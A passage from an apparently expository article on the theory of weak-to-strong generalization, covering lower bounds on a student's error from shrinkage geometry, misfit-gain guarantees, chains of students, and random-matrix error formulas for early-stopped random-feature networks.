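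Suppose the true class is the sign of $x_1$, the teacher is $0.8x_1+0.8x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variances 1 and 0.25. The teacher misclassifies 14.8% of inputs. After its first small steps, the student is proportional to $0.8x_1+0.2x_2$ and misclassifies 4.0%. With unlimited training, the student's direction converges to the teacher's, because only that direction reproduces all of the teacher's labels, and the student's error rate rises to 14.8%.

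Early stopping is in one respect easier here than with squared error, because the size of the output does not affect the predicted class. If the student stops while its coefficients are still small, their size does not add to its classification error. In the regression version of the same example, a student that stopped after its first few steps would have an error close to 1.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, 2026) shows that, for certain data distributions, a student trained by standard linear logistic regression almost inevitably outperforms its teacher, even if it has no more capacity, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory*. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) groups this result with that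 of Medvedev and colleagues because the student in both cases must stop training before it converges. The effect therefore also occurs with logistic loss, at least in linear models.

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, both networks also train with the logistic loss. When teacher-labeled data are abundant, the student's gain again appears early in training, and overtraining can reduce it. This student is a convolutional network whose features change during training, so a fixed set of eigenvalues no longer determines what it learns first.

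## Why the student's error stays above roughly the square of the teacher's

In the worked example with a million spurious directions, the error left after early stopping was essentially the teacher's undershoot. The student can't correct this undershoot because nothing in the teacher's labels shows that the target's coefficient should be 1.

Better features would not bring the student's error below roughly the square of the teacher's. Suppose the student's only feature is the target $f^*$ itself, and the student is trained to convergence. It learns $(1-L)f^*$, where $L$ is the teacher's error, so its error is $L^2$.

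Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of students, the student's error stays above roughly the square of the teacher's. Their proof covers any features and any stopping time, because it uses only one property of the training method.

### Fits that shrinking cannot improve

Suppose a method trains on the labels $g$ and returns the function $f$. This function is shrinkage-optimal with respect to $g$ if no scaled-down copy of it fits the labels better:

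$$\|f-g\|^2\le\|\alpha f-g\|^2\qquad\text{for all }0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The right-hand side is a quadratic function of $\alpha$ with its lowest point at $\alpha=\langle f,g\rangle/\|f\|^2$. Shrinking fails to help exactly when this point lies at 1 or beyond, so the condition amounts to $\langle f,g\rangle\ge\|f\|^2$. Completing the square turns it into

$$\big\|f-\tfrac12 g\big\|^2\le\tfrac14\|g\|^2 .$$

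In other words, $f$ lies in the ball that has the segment from the zero function to the labels $g$ as a diameter.

The teacher is trained on labels from the true target $f^*$. The trained teacher $f_T$ is an orthogonal projection of $f^*$, so $\langle f_T,f^*\rangle=\|f_T\|^2$. It therefore lies exactly on the surface of the target's ball, which has center $f^*/2$ and radius $\|f^*\|/2$.

The student's labels are the teacher's predictions. Gradient flow from zero gives it the function $f=\sum_k q_kb_ke_k$, where $b_k$ are the teacher's coefficients and each $q_k=1-e^{-\lambda_kt}$ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

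$$\langle f,f_T\rangle=\sum_k q_kb_k^2\;\ge\;\sum_k q_k^2b_k^2=\|f\|^2,$$

so the student stays inside the teacher's ball throughout training. A student of finite width has its own eigendirections and eigenvalues, but the same calculation applies to them.

Under some other training methods too, scaling down the trained function cannot improve its fit. If a method selects the best fit from a convex set of functions that includes zero, every scaled-down copy of the selected function is also in the set, so none can fit better. The same holds for methods that add a convex penalty that is smallest at zero, such as a ridge penalty. Shrinking the function never raises the penalty, so if it also improved the fit, the original function would not have been optimal.

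### From the target to the student's ball

It remains to find how close the teacher's ball comes to the target. Its center is $\tfrac12f_T$. The target has length 1, and $\|f_T\|^2$ and $\langle f_T,f^*\rangle$ both equal $1-L$, so

$$\big\|f^*-\tfrac12f_T\big\|^2=1-\langle f_T,f^*\rangle+\tfrac14\|f_T\|^2=\frac{1+3L}{4}.$$

The ball's radius is $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-L}$. The student cannot be closer to the target than the distance to the center minus the radius, and its error is a squared distance:

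$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}\;\ge\;\frac{\big(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\big)^2}{4}\;\ge\;\frac34L^2 .$$

A teacher with a ridge penalty is shrinkage-optimal but not an exact projection. Its function has a smaller norm than that of an exact projection with the same error $L$. This makes the student's ball smaller and moves its center away from the target, so the bound still holds.

For accurate teachers, the first expression is close to $L^2$. Its ratio to $L^2$ is lowest at $L=2/3$, where it is exactly $3/4$.

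| Teacher error | Lowest possible student error | Largest share of the teacher's error a student can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% |

The formula cannot be improved if the student's features can be anything. For example, when the teacher's error is 0.5, a student whose only feature is the target has error 0.25. If we tilt this feature slightly toward the teacher's function, the student learns 0.585 of the target instead of 0.5, but also copies a little of the teacher's mistake. With the best tilt, the student's error is 0.19, exactly the value in the table.

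Very wide random feature students have no such tailored feature. Oliveira and Paquette derive a slightly higher lower bound of $L^2$ on the error of these students, which holds at every stopping time and for any activation and target. The bound applies to the non-random formulas that approximate the teacher's and student's errors. Some ReLU students match it up to a constant factor.

### The contrast with boosting

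The teacher in the last row of the table has error 0.99, hardly better than always predicting zero, and no student in this setting can get below 0.90. Medvedev and colleagues write that the student cannot "boost" such a teacher.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the idea of turning a weak learner into a strong one to boosting, a family of methods that combines many weak learners, each only slightly better than chance, into one accurate predictor. But boosting uses the true labels in every round. With squared error, for example, each new learner can train on the difference between the true target and the sum of the earlier learners. If each one removes 1% of the remaining error, the error after $n$ learners is $0.99^n$ times its starting value, which falls below 1% of that value after 459 learners.

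A student has only the first learner's predictions. Without true labels, it cannot compute the difference that the second learner would train on.

### When the bound does not apply

The bound does not depend on how good the student's features are. It holds even if they are pretrained or designed for the task, as long as the top weights start at zero.

The lower bound fails if the top weights start from pretrained values. In the extreme case, the student already computes the target before it sees any labels, so it has no error if training stops immediately. More generally, a student that starts at a function $f_0$ stays in the ball whose diameter runs from $f_0$ to the teacher's function $f_T$. This ball contains the target $f^*$ whenever the starting error, $f_0-f^*$, and the teacher's error, $f_T-f^*$, have a zero or negative inner product, and the geometry then gives no lower bound. A penalty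 that pulls the weights toward pretrained values instead of zero has the same effect.

The teacher must also be shrinkage-optimal with respect to the true target. If a badly trained teacher predicts $2f^*$, its error is 1, but a student that stops training halfway to the teacher's predictions computes $f^*$ exactly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a less artificial case, in which the teacher's ridge penalty is too small and the student outperforms the teacher by compensating for the missing regularization.

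Even with a shrinkage-optimal teacher, scaling the student up after training can bring its error below the bound. An exact projection has squared length $1-L$, so anyone who knows that the target has length 1 can calculate $L$ from the teacher's predictions alone and divide the student's output by $1-L$. In the worked example, this would lower the student's error at $t=10$ from 0.000097 to about 0.00000001. The scaled-up function fits the teacher's labels worse than before, so it is no longer shrinkage-optimal.

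Scale also explains why the bound does little to constrain classification accuracy. The function $0.01f^*$ has a squared error of 0.98, but its sign is correct for every input. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) prove that a student can classify almost perfectly even when its teacher is close to random guessing. Their teacher and student are both linear classifiers with more features than training examples, and each fits its training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. The student can represent the teacher's function, and the proof requires the number of teacher-labeled examples to be large enough but below an upper limit.

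In Wu and Sahai's model, the student's accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan\rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the true signal to everything else in its output. A ratio of 10 gives an accuracy of 97%, whatever the size of the output. So a student can be highly accurate even if its teacher is barely competent. The student also needs better features than the teacher, with the true direction more prominent among them. If the two feature sets have the same parameters, the student fails wherever the teacher does.

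### Chains of students

The proof above does not rule out getting below the bound with a chain of students, in which the first labels data for the second, the second for the third, and so on. The second student lies in the first student's ball, which can extend outside the teacher's.

What does carry over from one student to the next is a limit on length. The condition $\langle f,g\rangle\ge\|f\|^2$ implies $\|f\|\le\|g\|$, because an overlap is never larger than the product of the two lengths. No student in the chain can therefore be longer than the teacher, whose length is at most $\sqrt{1-L}$. The target has length 1, so every student in the chain satisfies

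$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}\;\ge\;\big(1-\sqrt{1-L}\big)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14L^2 .$$

A teacher with error 0.99 still cannot lead to a student with an error below 0.81, however long the chain.

With features chosen by hand, a chain can reach a lower error than any single student. For a teacher with error 0.5, the angle between its function and the target is 45 degrees. Suppose the first student has one feature, halfway between these functions, and the second has the target as its only feature. Each student projects its labels onto its feature, and the second ends with error 0.157, below the single-student limit of 0.19. Adding students and making the angle between successive functions smaller brings the error down toward 0.086, the chain bound for this teacher.

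Very wide random feature students cannot make such turns because they share the same eigendirections. Each student multiplies the coefficient it receives along $e_k$ by a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is also between 0 and 1. The last student's function is therefore shrinkage-optimal with respect to the original teacher's, and the stronger bound for a single student applies to the whole chain.

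Repeated shrinkage can also cause underfitting. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes a model that repeatedly retrains on its own predictions with a penalty on the fitted function. Each round reduces the number of basis functions the model can effectively use. A few rounds may reduce overfitting, but further rounds can leave too few basis functions to fit the target.

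Neither bound limits the language models used as students in *Trust Functions* (2026), because they start from pretrained weights. The paper describes a chain on strategy games that starts with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher and ends with a 14-billion-parameter student. A learned filter selects which of each teacher's labels to trust. Gains accumulated along the chain, and the last student scored 48.2, compared with 39.1 in a chain without the filter.

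### A guaranteed gain from misfit

The bounds so far limit how much a student can gain. Charikar and colleagues prove a guarantee in the other direction, based on the misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. Under two conditions,

$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}\;\le\;L_{\mathrm{TE}}-\text{misfit} .$$

The student must pick the function closest to the teacher's labels from a convex set, and this set must contain the true target (realizability). The teacher can be any function.

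The argument is again geometric. Let $f_S$ be the student's function, and imagine moving from it a small step toward the target. Convexity keeps this step inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the teacher's labels. Hence $\langle f_T-f_S,\,f^*-f_S\rangle\le0$, which means that the triangle formed by teacher, student and target has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras, or more generally the law of cosines,

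$$\|f_T-f^*\|^2\;\ge\;\|f_T-f_S\|^2+\|f_S-f^*\|^2 .$$

The left side is the teacher's error, and the terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. If the set is a linear subspace, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

Realizability matters a great deal here, as an example by Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, makes clear. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$. The teacher's labels are $2u+z+v$, and the student can only represent combinations of $u$ and $z$. It therefore learns $2u+z$, and the misfit is 1. If the target is $\tfrac12u+v$, the teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse by 1. If the target is $-\tfrac12u-v$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, and the student is better by 3. The labels and the misfit are identical in both cases. (The target is not scaled to length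 1 in this example.)

Charikar and colleagues also cover a student that can only approximate the target. If the best function in the student's set has error $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For example, an approximation error of 0.01 adds about 0.1, up to a constant factor. A finite number of labeled examples adds further terms.

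*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. The inequality requires a convex set of possible students, but the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. The student is therefore a weighted average of $k$ classifiers, which adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt k$. The student must also minimize a reversed version of the usual training loss.

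In experiments with language models, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used a small GPT-2 as the teacher for three larger versions. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss on all four data sets. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality, probably because realizability failed. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When the teacher's and students' errors were measured against the best strong model instead of the truth, the gain and misfit were much closer.

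*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming convexity or realizability by averaging over the randomness of the two models. Its inequality has an extra term, which is small if the student is close to the average of all teachers that could have produced it. If the student is an infinitely wide random feature model stopped at a known time $t$, only one teacher could have produced it, because dividing each of the student's coefficients by $1-e^{-\lambda_kt}$ recovers the teacher exactly. The inequality then reduces to the triangle inequality, which does not guarantee that the student improves on its teacher.

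### How the two results fit together

If the student's set of functions contains zero and the target, and the teacher is shrinkage-optimal, both results apply. The misfit is then at most the gain, which is at most the teacher's error minus the lower bound on the student's error. For a barely competent teacher with error 0.99, the misfit is at most about 0.095, so the student can disagree with the teacher only slightly.

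If the set does not contain zero, the lower bound can fail while the misfit guarantee still holds. The simplest example is a set that contains only the target. The student then computes the target whatever the labels are, so its error is zero and the misfit equals the teacher's entire error.

The misfit guarantee does not directly cover the early-stopped student. This student can represent the teacher's function almost exactly, so its best fit to the labels has almost no misfit, and the guaranteed gain is close to zero. However, early stopping roughly restricts the student to the fast directions. If the cutoff were perfectly sharp, the student would be the projection of the teacher's function onto these directions, which contain the target, and the gain would equal the misfit.

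In the worked example, this is nearly true at $t=10$, when the misfit is 0.00969 and the gain is 0.00971. At $t=1$ the misfit is much larger, about 0.14, but only because the student has not yet learned the target. Its error at that point exceeds the teacher's by 0.13.

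## Error formulas from random matrix theory

The upper and lower bounds so far on the student's error are often far apart for ReLU networks. Random matrix theory gives the error itself at every stopping time, up to deviations that shrink as the network grows. The formulas are deterministic and require only the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's coefficients and the teacher's width.

### Why the random draw hardly matters

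Two wide teachers with different random units make different mistakes, but the sizes of their errors are almost the same. In the worked example with one coordinate of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.0001, each of the teacher's 10,000 units has a coefficient $z_i$ along the target, which is a standard Gaussian number, and a spurious part with a squared length of about 100. Let $G$ be the matrix of overlaps between the spurious parts. The overlaps between whole units are then $G+zz^\top$, and solving the teacher's linear equations gives

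$$L_{\mathrm{TE}}=\frac{1}{1+q},\qquad q=z^\top G^{-1}z .$$

The spurious parts are nearly perpendicular, so $G$ is close to 100 times the identity matrix and $q$ is close to $\sum_i z_i^2/100$. Each $z_i^2$ varies a lot, but the sum of 10,000 of them has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141, so $q$ is about 100 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The small remaining overlaps between spurious parts raise the mean of $q$ to 101. The teacher's error is therefore 1/102, or 0.0098, give or take 1.4%.

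A deterministic equivalent is a formula for the fixed value that a random quantity like this one settles near. The average over all draws could serve as this value but is usually hard to compute, so Oliveira and Paquette instead use an equation that the value satisfies if one ignores terms that vanish in large networks.

### The teacher's equation

The same reasoning works for any eigendirection $e_k$. Let $s_k$ be the squared length of the part of $e_k$ that the teacher's units can form, so $s_k=1$ means that the teacher can represent $e_k$ exactly. The units' coefficients along $e_k$ are $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ times standard Gaussian numbers, which gives $s_k=q_k/(1+q_k)$ with $q_k=\lambda_k\,z^\top G_k^{-1}z$. Here $G_k$ contains the overlaps between the units with direction $e_k$ left out. Since $z$ is independent of $G_k$, the product $z^\top G_k^{-1}z$ settles near the trace of $G_k^{-1}$,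 the sum of its diagonal entries. Leaving out one direction among very many barely changes this trace, so it is about the same for every $k$. Call it $1/\nu$. Then

$$s_k\approx\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\nu}.$$

It remains to find $\nu$. The teacher's functions form a space of $m$ dimensions, and for any such space the $s_k$ add up to exactly $m$. Hence

$$\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\nu}=m .$$

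Oliveira and Paquette write this as $\mathrm{tr}[\Psi(\Psi+\nu I)^{-1}]=m$, where $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The left side falls steadily as $\nu$ grows, so there is exactly one positive solution as long as $m$ is smaller than the number of nonzero eigenvalues. (With more units than that, the teacher can represent everything the kernel contains.) For a target with coefficients $c_k$, the teacher's error is

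$$L_{\mathrm{TE}}\approx\sum_k c_k^2\,\frac{\nu}{\lambda_k+\nu}.$$

In the worked example the equation reads

$$\frac{1}{1+\nu}+\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times0.0001}{0.0001+\nu}=10{,}000 .$$

The first term is about 0.99, so the second must be 9,999.01, which gives $\nu\approx0.0099$. The teacher's error is $\nu/(1+\nu)\approx0.0098$, as before.

The formula is surprisingly accurate for tiny networks too. For two inputs with variances 1 and 0.25 and a single hidden unit, the solution is $\nu=0.5$ and the predicted error is 1/3. With Gaussian bottom weights, this is exactly the average error over all draws. In a tiny network, however, the error of a single draw can be far from the average. The draw $u=(1,1)$ gave an error of 0.20, and other draws give anything from 0 to 1.

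The number $\nu$ acts like a ridge penalty. On average, the teacher learns a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\nu)$ of the target's coefficient along $e_k$, the same fraction that ridge regression on the full kernel would learn with penalty $\nu$ and unlimited data. This implicit penalty comes from the teacher's shortage of units. The fraction is close to 1 when $\lambda_k$ is much larger than $\nu$ and close to 0 when $\lambda_k$ is much smaller, so Oliveira and Paquette interpret $\nu$ as the eigenvalue at the edge of the teacher's capacity, with about $m$ eigenvalues above it.

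The number of eigenvalues above $\nu$ can be far smaller than the number of dimensions the teacher has. In the worked example, the teacher has 10,000 units but only one eigenvalue exceeds $\nu$. The other 9,999 dimensions are spread over a million weak directions, and the teacher can form about 1% of each.

For a ReLU teacher with 256 units in 32 dimensions, the equation gives $\nu\approx8.5\times10^{-6}$, which is between the eigenvalues of the linear directions ($2.4\times10^{-4}$) and the quadratic directions ($4.6\times10^{-6}$).

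| Degree | Eigendirections | Share of each that the teacher can form | Dimensions used | Share of the teacher's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.8% | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 32 | 97% | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 527 | 35% | 187 | 76% |
| 4 and above | over 50,000 | under 0.05% | 37 | 23% |

For a linear target, this teacher has an error of about 0.033. The last column of the table comes from the student's formula.

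### Bias and variance of the student

For a very wide student that stops at time $t$, Oliveira and Paquette obtain an error of $B(t)+V(t)$, where

$$B(t)=\sum_k c_k^2\left(\frac{\nu+\lambda_k e^{-\lambda_k t}}{\lambda_k+\nu}\right)^2,$$

$$V(t)=\left[\sum_k c_k^2\,\frac{\nu\lambda_k}{(\lambda_k+\nu)^2}\right]\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(1-e^{-\lambda_j t})^2}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{(\lambda_j+\nu)^2}.$$

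The first term is the squared bias, the error of the average student over all draws of the teacher's units. The average teacher has learned a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\nu)$ of the target along $e_k$, and the student has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_kt}$ of that. The expression in the large parentheses is one minus the product of these two fractions, which is the fraction of the target the average student has not learned. It falls with time but never below $\nu/(\lambda_k+\nu)$, the fraction the average teacher has not learned.

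The second term is the variance, which comes from the mistakes specific to one teacher. The factor in square brackets is the variance of the teacher's function, which depends on the target. The weights $w_j$ give the share of this variance along each eigendirection and are independent of the target. The student has copied a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_jt}$ of the teacher's mistake along $e_j$, and the error contains the square of this fraction.

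The weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\nu)^2$ is largest at $\lambda=\nu$. When a direction's eigenvalue is much larger than $\nu$, the teacher has enough units to get its coefficient nearly right. When the eigenvalue is much smaller, the units contain too little of the direction to cause much error. The teacher's error in a single direction is therefore typically largest when the eigenvalue is near $\nu$. The total error also depends on the number of directions. The ReLU teacher above has 76% of its variance in the 527 quadratic directions and nearly a quarter in directions of degree 4 and above, even though each of those higher-degree directions contributes almost nothing.

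At time zero all the exponentials are 1. The bias is then $\sum_kc_k^2=1$, the variance is 0, and the error is that of a network that always predicts zero. As $t$ goes to infinity the exponentials vanish, and the two terms add up to

$$\sum_k c_k^2\,\frac{\nu^2+\nu\lambda_k}{(\lambda_k+\nu)^2}=\sum_k c_k^2\,\frac{\nu}{\lambda_k+\nu}=L_{\mathrm{TE}} ,$$

so a fully trained student has the teacher's error, as it should.

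We can bound $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$ from below for these students by dropping the variance and the exponentials, which leaves $\sum_kc_k^2\,(\nu/(\lambda_k+\nu))^2$. Because the $c_k^2$ add up to 1, this sum is a weighted average of squares, so it is never smaller than the square of the weighted average.

In the worked example at $t=10$, the bias is 0.000097 and the variance is about 0.00000002, matching the earlier direct calculation. For the ReLU teacher with 256 units and a linear target, the formula gives the smallest error near $t=27{,}000$, where the bias is 0.00122 and the variance is 0.00054. The student's error of 0.00176 is about a nineteenth of the teacher's, even though this teacher is narrower than the general ReLU guarantee requires. Because the bias only falls and the variance only rises as $t$ grows, one can also use the formula to find which stopping times help for which teachers.

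### Why the student's formula needs two resolvents

Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the part of a function that the teacher's units cannot form. The teacher leaves $Pf^*$ unlearned, so its error is $\langle Pf^*,Pf^*\rangle$. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so this equals $\langle f^*,Pf^*\rangle$, which contains only one $P$. Replacing $P$ by its average, which multiplies the coefficient along $e_k$ by $\nu/(\lambda_k+\nu)$, gives the teacher's formula.

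This simplification fails with early stopping. The student's squared error then contains the term $\langle Pf^*,S\,Pf^*\rangle$, where $S$ multiplies each direction by $(1-e^{-\lambda_kt})^2$. Because $S$ is between the two copies of $P$, they can't be combined into one. Replacing each copy separately by its average would also be wrong, because it would describe a student that learned from the average of all teachers. In the example with two inputs, this averaging would remove the spurious $x_2$ term.

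Both calculations use the resolvent, which for a symmetric matrix $H$ and a number $z$ is the matrix $(H-zI)^{-1}$. Here $H$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over all units, where $g$ lists a unit's coefficients along the eigendirections. Functions perpendicular to all units have eigenvalue zero. As $z$ approaches zero, the resolvent grows like $-1/z$ on these functions and stays bounded on the span of the units, so its behavior near zero determines $P$.

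One copy of $P$ therefore requires one resolvent, and $PSP$ requires a product of two resolvents with $S$ between them. Oliveira and Paquette get this product by adding a small multiple $\varepsilon S$ to $H$ and differentiating the resolvent with respect to $\varepsilon$. The deterministic equivalent of the resolvent depends on $\varepsilon$ both directly and through the self-consistent quantity that determines $\nu$, so its derivative has two terms. The term from the direct dependence is the product of the averages, which belongs to the bias, and the other term is the variance that the naive replacement misses.

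### Formulas for a single network, and double descent

Error formulas for networks trained once on true labels predate those for the two-stage version. Mei and Montanari computed the exact limiting error of random feature ridge regression when the number of examples, the width and the input dimension grow in proportion. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) covers inputs on a sphere when the number of examples and the width grow as powers of the dimension. Simon and colleagues had conjectured a general formula from non-rigorous arguments. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz proved it in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024), under a condition on how tightly certain sums over the eigendirections concentrate. Their proof assumes no relation between the input dimension and either the width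 or the number of examples.

With a finite sample, one number $\nu$ is no longer enough. For a network with $m$ units, $n$ examples and ridge penalty $\rho$, there are two effective penalties $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. After some rearranging, the equations for them read

$$\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\mu_2}\;=\;n-\frac{\rho}{\mu_1}\;=\;m\left(1-\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2}\right).$$

Here the network's output is divided by $\sqrt m$, and the penalty is added to the sum of squared errors over the examples. The sum on the left is the effective number of directions the network fits, which can't exceed the number of examples or the width. The first penalty, $\mu_1$, accounts for the random choice of examples with the units held fixed. The second, $\mu_2$, also accounts for the random units. With unlimited data, $\mu_1$ goes to zero and $\mu_2$ becomes the $\nu$ of the teacher's equation. In an infinitely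 wide network, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are equal.

These equations also describe double descent. As a network trained on a fixed number of examples gets wider, its error first falls, then rises to a sharp peak where the width equals the number of examples, and then falls again. If there is almost no ridge penalty and $m<n$, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{n-m}$$

to the error. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, this is 0.1 for 500 units, 0.9 for 900 units and 9.9 for 990 units, almost ten times the error of always predicting zero. At $m=n$ the network has just enough weights to fit every label, including the noise, and usually needs enormous weights to do it. Beyond that point many exact fits exist, and training with a vanishing penalty selects the one with the smallest weights.

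Defilippis and colleagues find that the error exactly at the peak is proportional to $1/\sqrt\rho$, so multiplying the penalty by 100 divides the error by 10. A teacher with unlimited data has no such peak, because its $\nu$ only falls as the width grows, and its error falls with it.

Defilippis and colleagues also show that, in typical cases, the actual error differs from the formula's prediction by a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is multiplicative, so the margin shrinks along with the error. Their formula also matched simulations on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with 300 training images.

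### A student with finite data

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a teacher and a student that both train by ridge regression on finite samples. The teacher trains on noisy true labels, and the student trains on fresh inputs labeled with the teacher's predictions, with no further noise. Each network has its own width, sample size and ridge penalty, and so its own pair $\mu_1,\mu_2$. The formula for the student's error combines these four numbers with the eigenvalues and the target. One part of the error would remain even if the teacher's training labels were noiseless, and the other part comes from the noise in those labels.

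The multiplicative guarantee of Defilippis and colleagues applies to the teacher. For the student, Wu and colleagues prove only an additive guarantee. Its margin is again of order one over the square root of the smallest width or sample size, but it multiplies a quantity that is at least 1 for a target of length 1, rather than the student's error.

This difference matters a lot when errors are small. Suppose both networks have 10,000 units and 10,000 examples, and the formulas give errors of 0.0098 for the teacher and 0.0001 for the student. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem guarantees the teacher's error to within about 0.0001 but the student's only to within 0.01. That margin is a hundred times the student's predicted error and about as large as the teacher's, so the theorem could not establish that the student is better.

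The additive form is strong enough when the errors shrink more slowly than the margin. According to Wu and colleagues, this happens in some settings where the eigenvalues decay slowly and much of the target lies in weak directions. In some of these, the teacher's error does not shrink with more data, while the student's falls at the best possible rate. They conjecture that a multiplicative guarantee holds for the student as well. They also note that their framework relies on ridge penalties and does not directly cover early stopping, so their theorem does not establish the formula of Oliveira and Paquette.

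Simulations by Wu and colleagues suggest that the student's formula is much more accurate than the guarantee. One test used synthetic Gaussian inputs and tanh hidden units, and the true labels were a smooth S-shaped function of one projection of the input, plus noise. Another used MNIST images of handwritten digits as inputs. The teacher and student had equal widths and sample sizes, and the student had twice the teacher's ridge penalty. Over ten runs per setting, the measured student errors closely followed the predicted curves as the width varied. However, these predictions relied on eigenvalues and target coefficients that first had to be estimated from a large data set. A third test, with linear units and 20,000 input dimensions, needed no such estimates, and its errors matched the formula just as well.

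### Gaussian universality

The derivation of the teacher's equation treats a unit's coefficients along different eigendirections as independent Gaussian numbers, so for ReLU units it relies on Gaussian universality. We can expect universality because each coefficient enters only through sums over many units and directions, and such sums tend to depend only on the coefficients' averages and covariances.

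For their ReLU results, Oliveira and Paquette explicitly assume that the ratio of the actual error to the error given by the formula tends to 1 as the dimension grows, for both the teacher and the student at the stopping times they use. This assumption covers both replacing the actual coefficients with Gaussian ones and dropping small terms. They do not prove that the small terms can be dropped from their two-stage formula, even with linear units, and regard this as a technical matter.

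Their simulations test the assumption directly. The target was a quadratic harmonic, the ReLU teacher had $d^3$ units, and they computed all averages over inputs exactly, so the teacher's random units were the only source of randomness. At the chosen stopping time, the formula's prediction was below the average simulated student error by 15% in 8 dimensions, 4% in 16 and 1% in 28. In 28 dimensions, where the teacher had 21,952 units, the ratio of the student's error to the square of the teacher's error was 1.067 in simulation and 1.066 by the formula. These results are good evidence for the assumption for this target, but they cover only one target in at most 28 dimensions.

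Hu and Lu proved universality for random feature models when the width, the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion. For ridge regression with squared error, universality also holds when the width and the number of examples grow like higher powers of the dimension, as Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. These theorems concern a single round of training on true labels.

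The failures that Wen and colleagues found involve losses other than squared error. They let the width and the number of examples grow like $d^2$ and compared two kinds of targets with the same Gaussian approximation: a random polynomial in all the inputs, and a function of a single projection of the input. In simulations with ReLU units, 50 dimensions and 1,250 examples, the Gaussian prediction was correct for the random polynomial in every case. For the single-projection target, it was correct when training and testing both used squared error, but failed when they trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers, or measured the share of misclassified inputs.

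Suppose the target is $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $z$ is the projection of the input and has a standard Gaussian distribution. This function has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is positive for only 32% of inputs instead of 50%. A network that learns part of the target has the same skewed component in its output. A Gaussian approximation still predicts the squared error correctly, because that depends only on means and covariances, but it can mispredict the misclassification rate, which depends on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues correct this by keeping a few non-Gaussian components along the target's projection and treating the rest as Gaussian.

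So this failure doesn't affect the squared-error formulas for teacher and student, but there is no similar guarantee for formulas that describe networks trained with the logistic loss. Universality can also fail because of the inputs. When the data form several Gaussian clusters, replacing them by a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance can give the wrong error, for instance if the clusters have different covariances.

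## When to stop training, and targets with several components

The best stopping time depends on the target. Oliveira and Paquette work out this dependence for ReLU units on the sphere, using their formula $B(t)+V(t)$ for the student's error. The teacher has $d^a$ units, with $a$ fixed, and the dimension $d$ goes to infinity. Every error is then roughly a power of $d$, so we can compare exponents to find which stopping times work. These ReLU results all assume Gaussian universality.

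### Targets of a single degree

Suppose the target is a spherical harmonic of degree $k$. To find the teacher's error we need $\nu$, the eigenvalue at the edge of the teacher's capacity. Degree $j$ has about $d^j$ eigendirections with eigenvalues of about $d^{-(j+1)}$, so the eigenvalues of each degree add up to something of order $1/d$. Degrees below $a$ contain far fewer than $d^a$ directions, and the teacher can represent nearly all of them. Most of its dimensions go to higher degrees, where it can form only a fraction $\lambda/\nu$ of each direction. These fractions have to add up to about $d^a$, so $(1/d)/\nu$ is of order $d^a$ and $\nu$ is of order $d^{-(a+1)}$. The teacher's error is $\nu/(\lambda_k+\nu)$, which is of order

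$$L_{\mathrm{TE}}\approx d^{-(a-k)}\qquad\text{if } a>k,$$

and of order 1 if $a\le k$.

For the student, Oliveira and Paquette choose the stopping time

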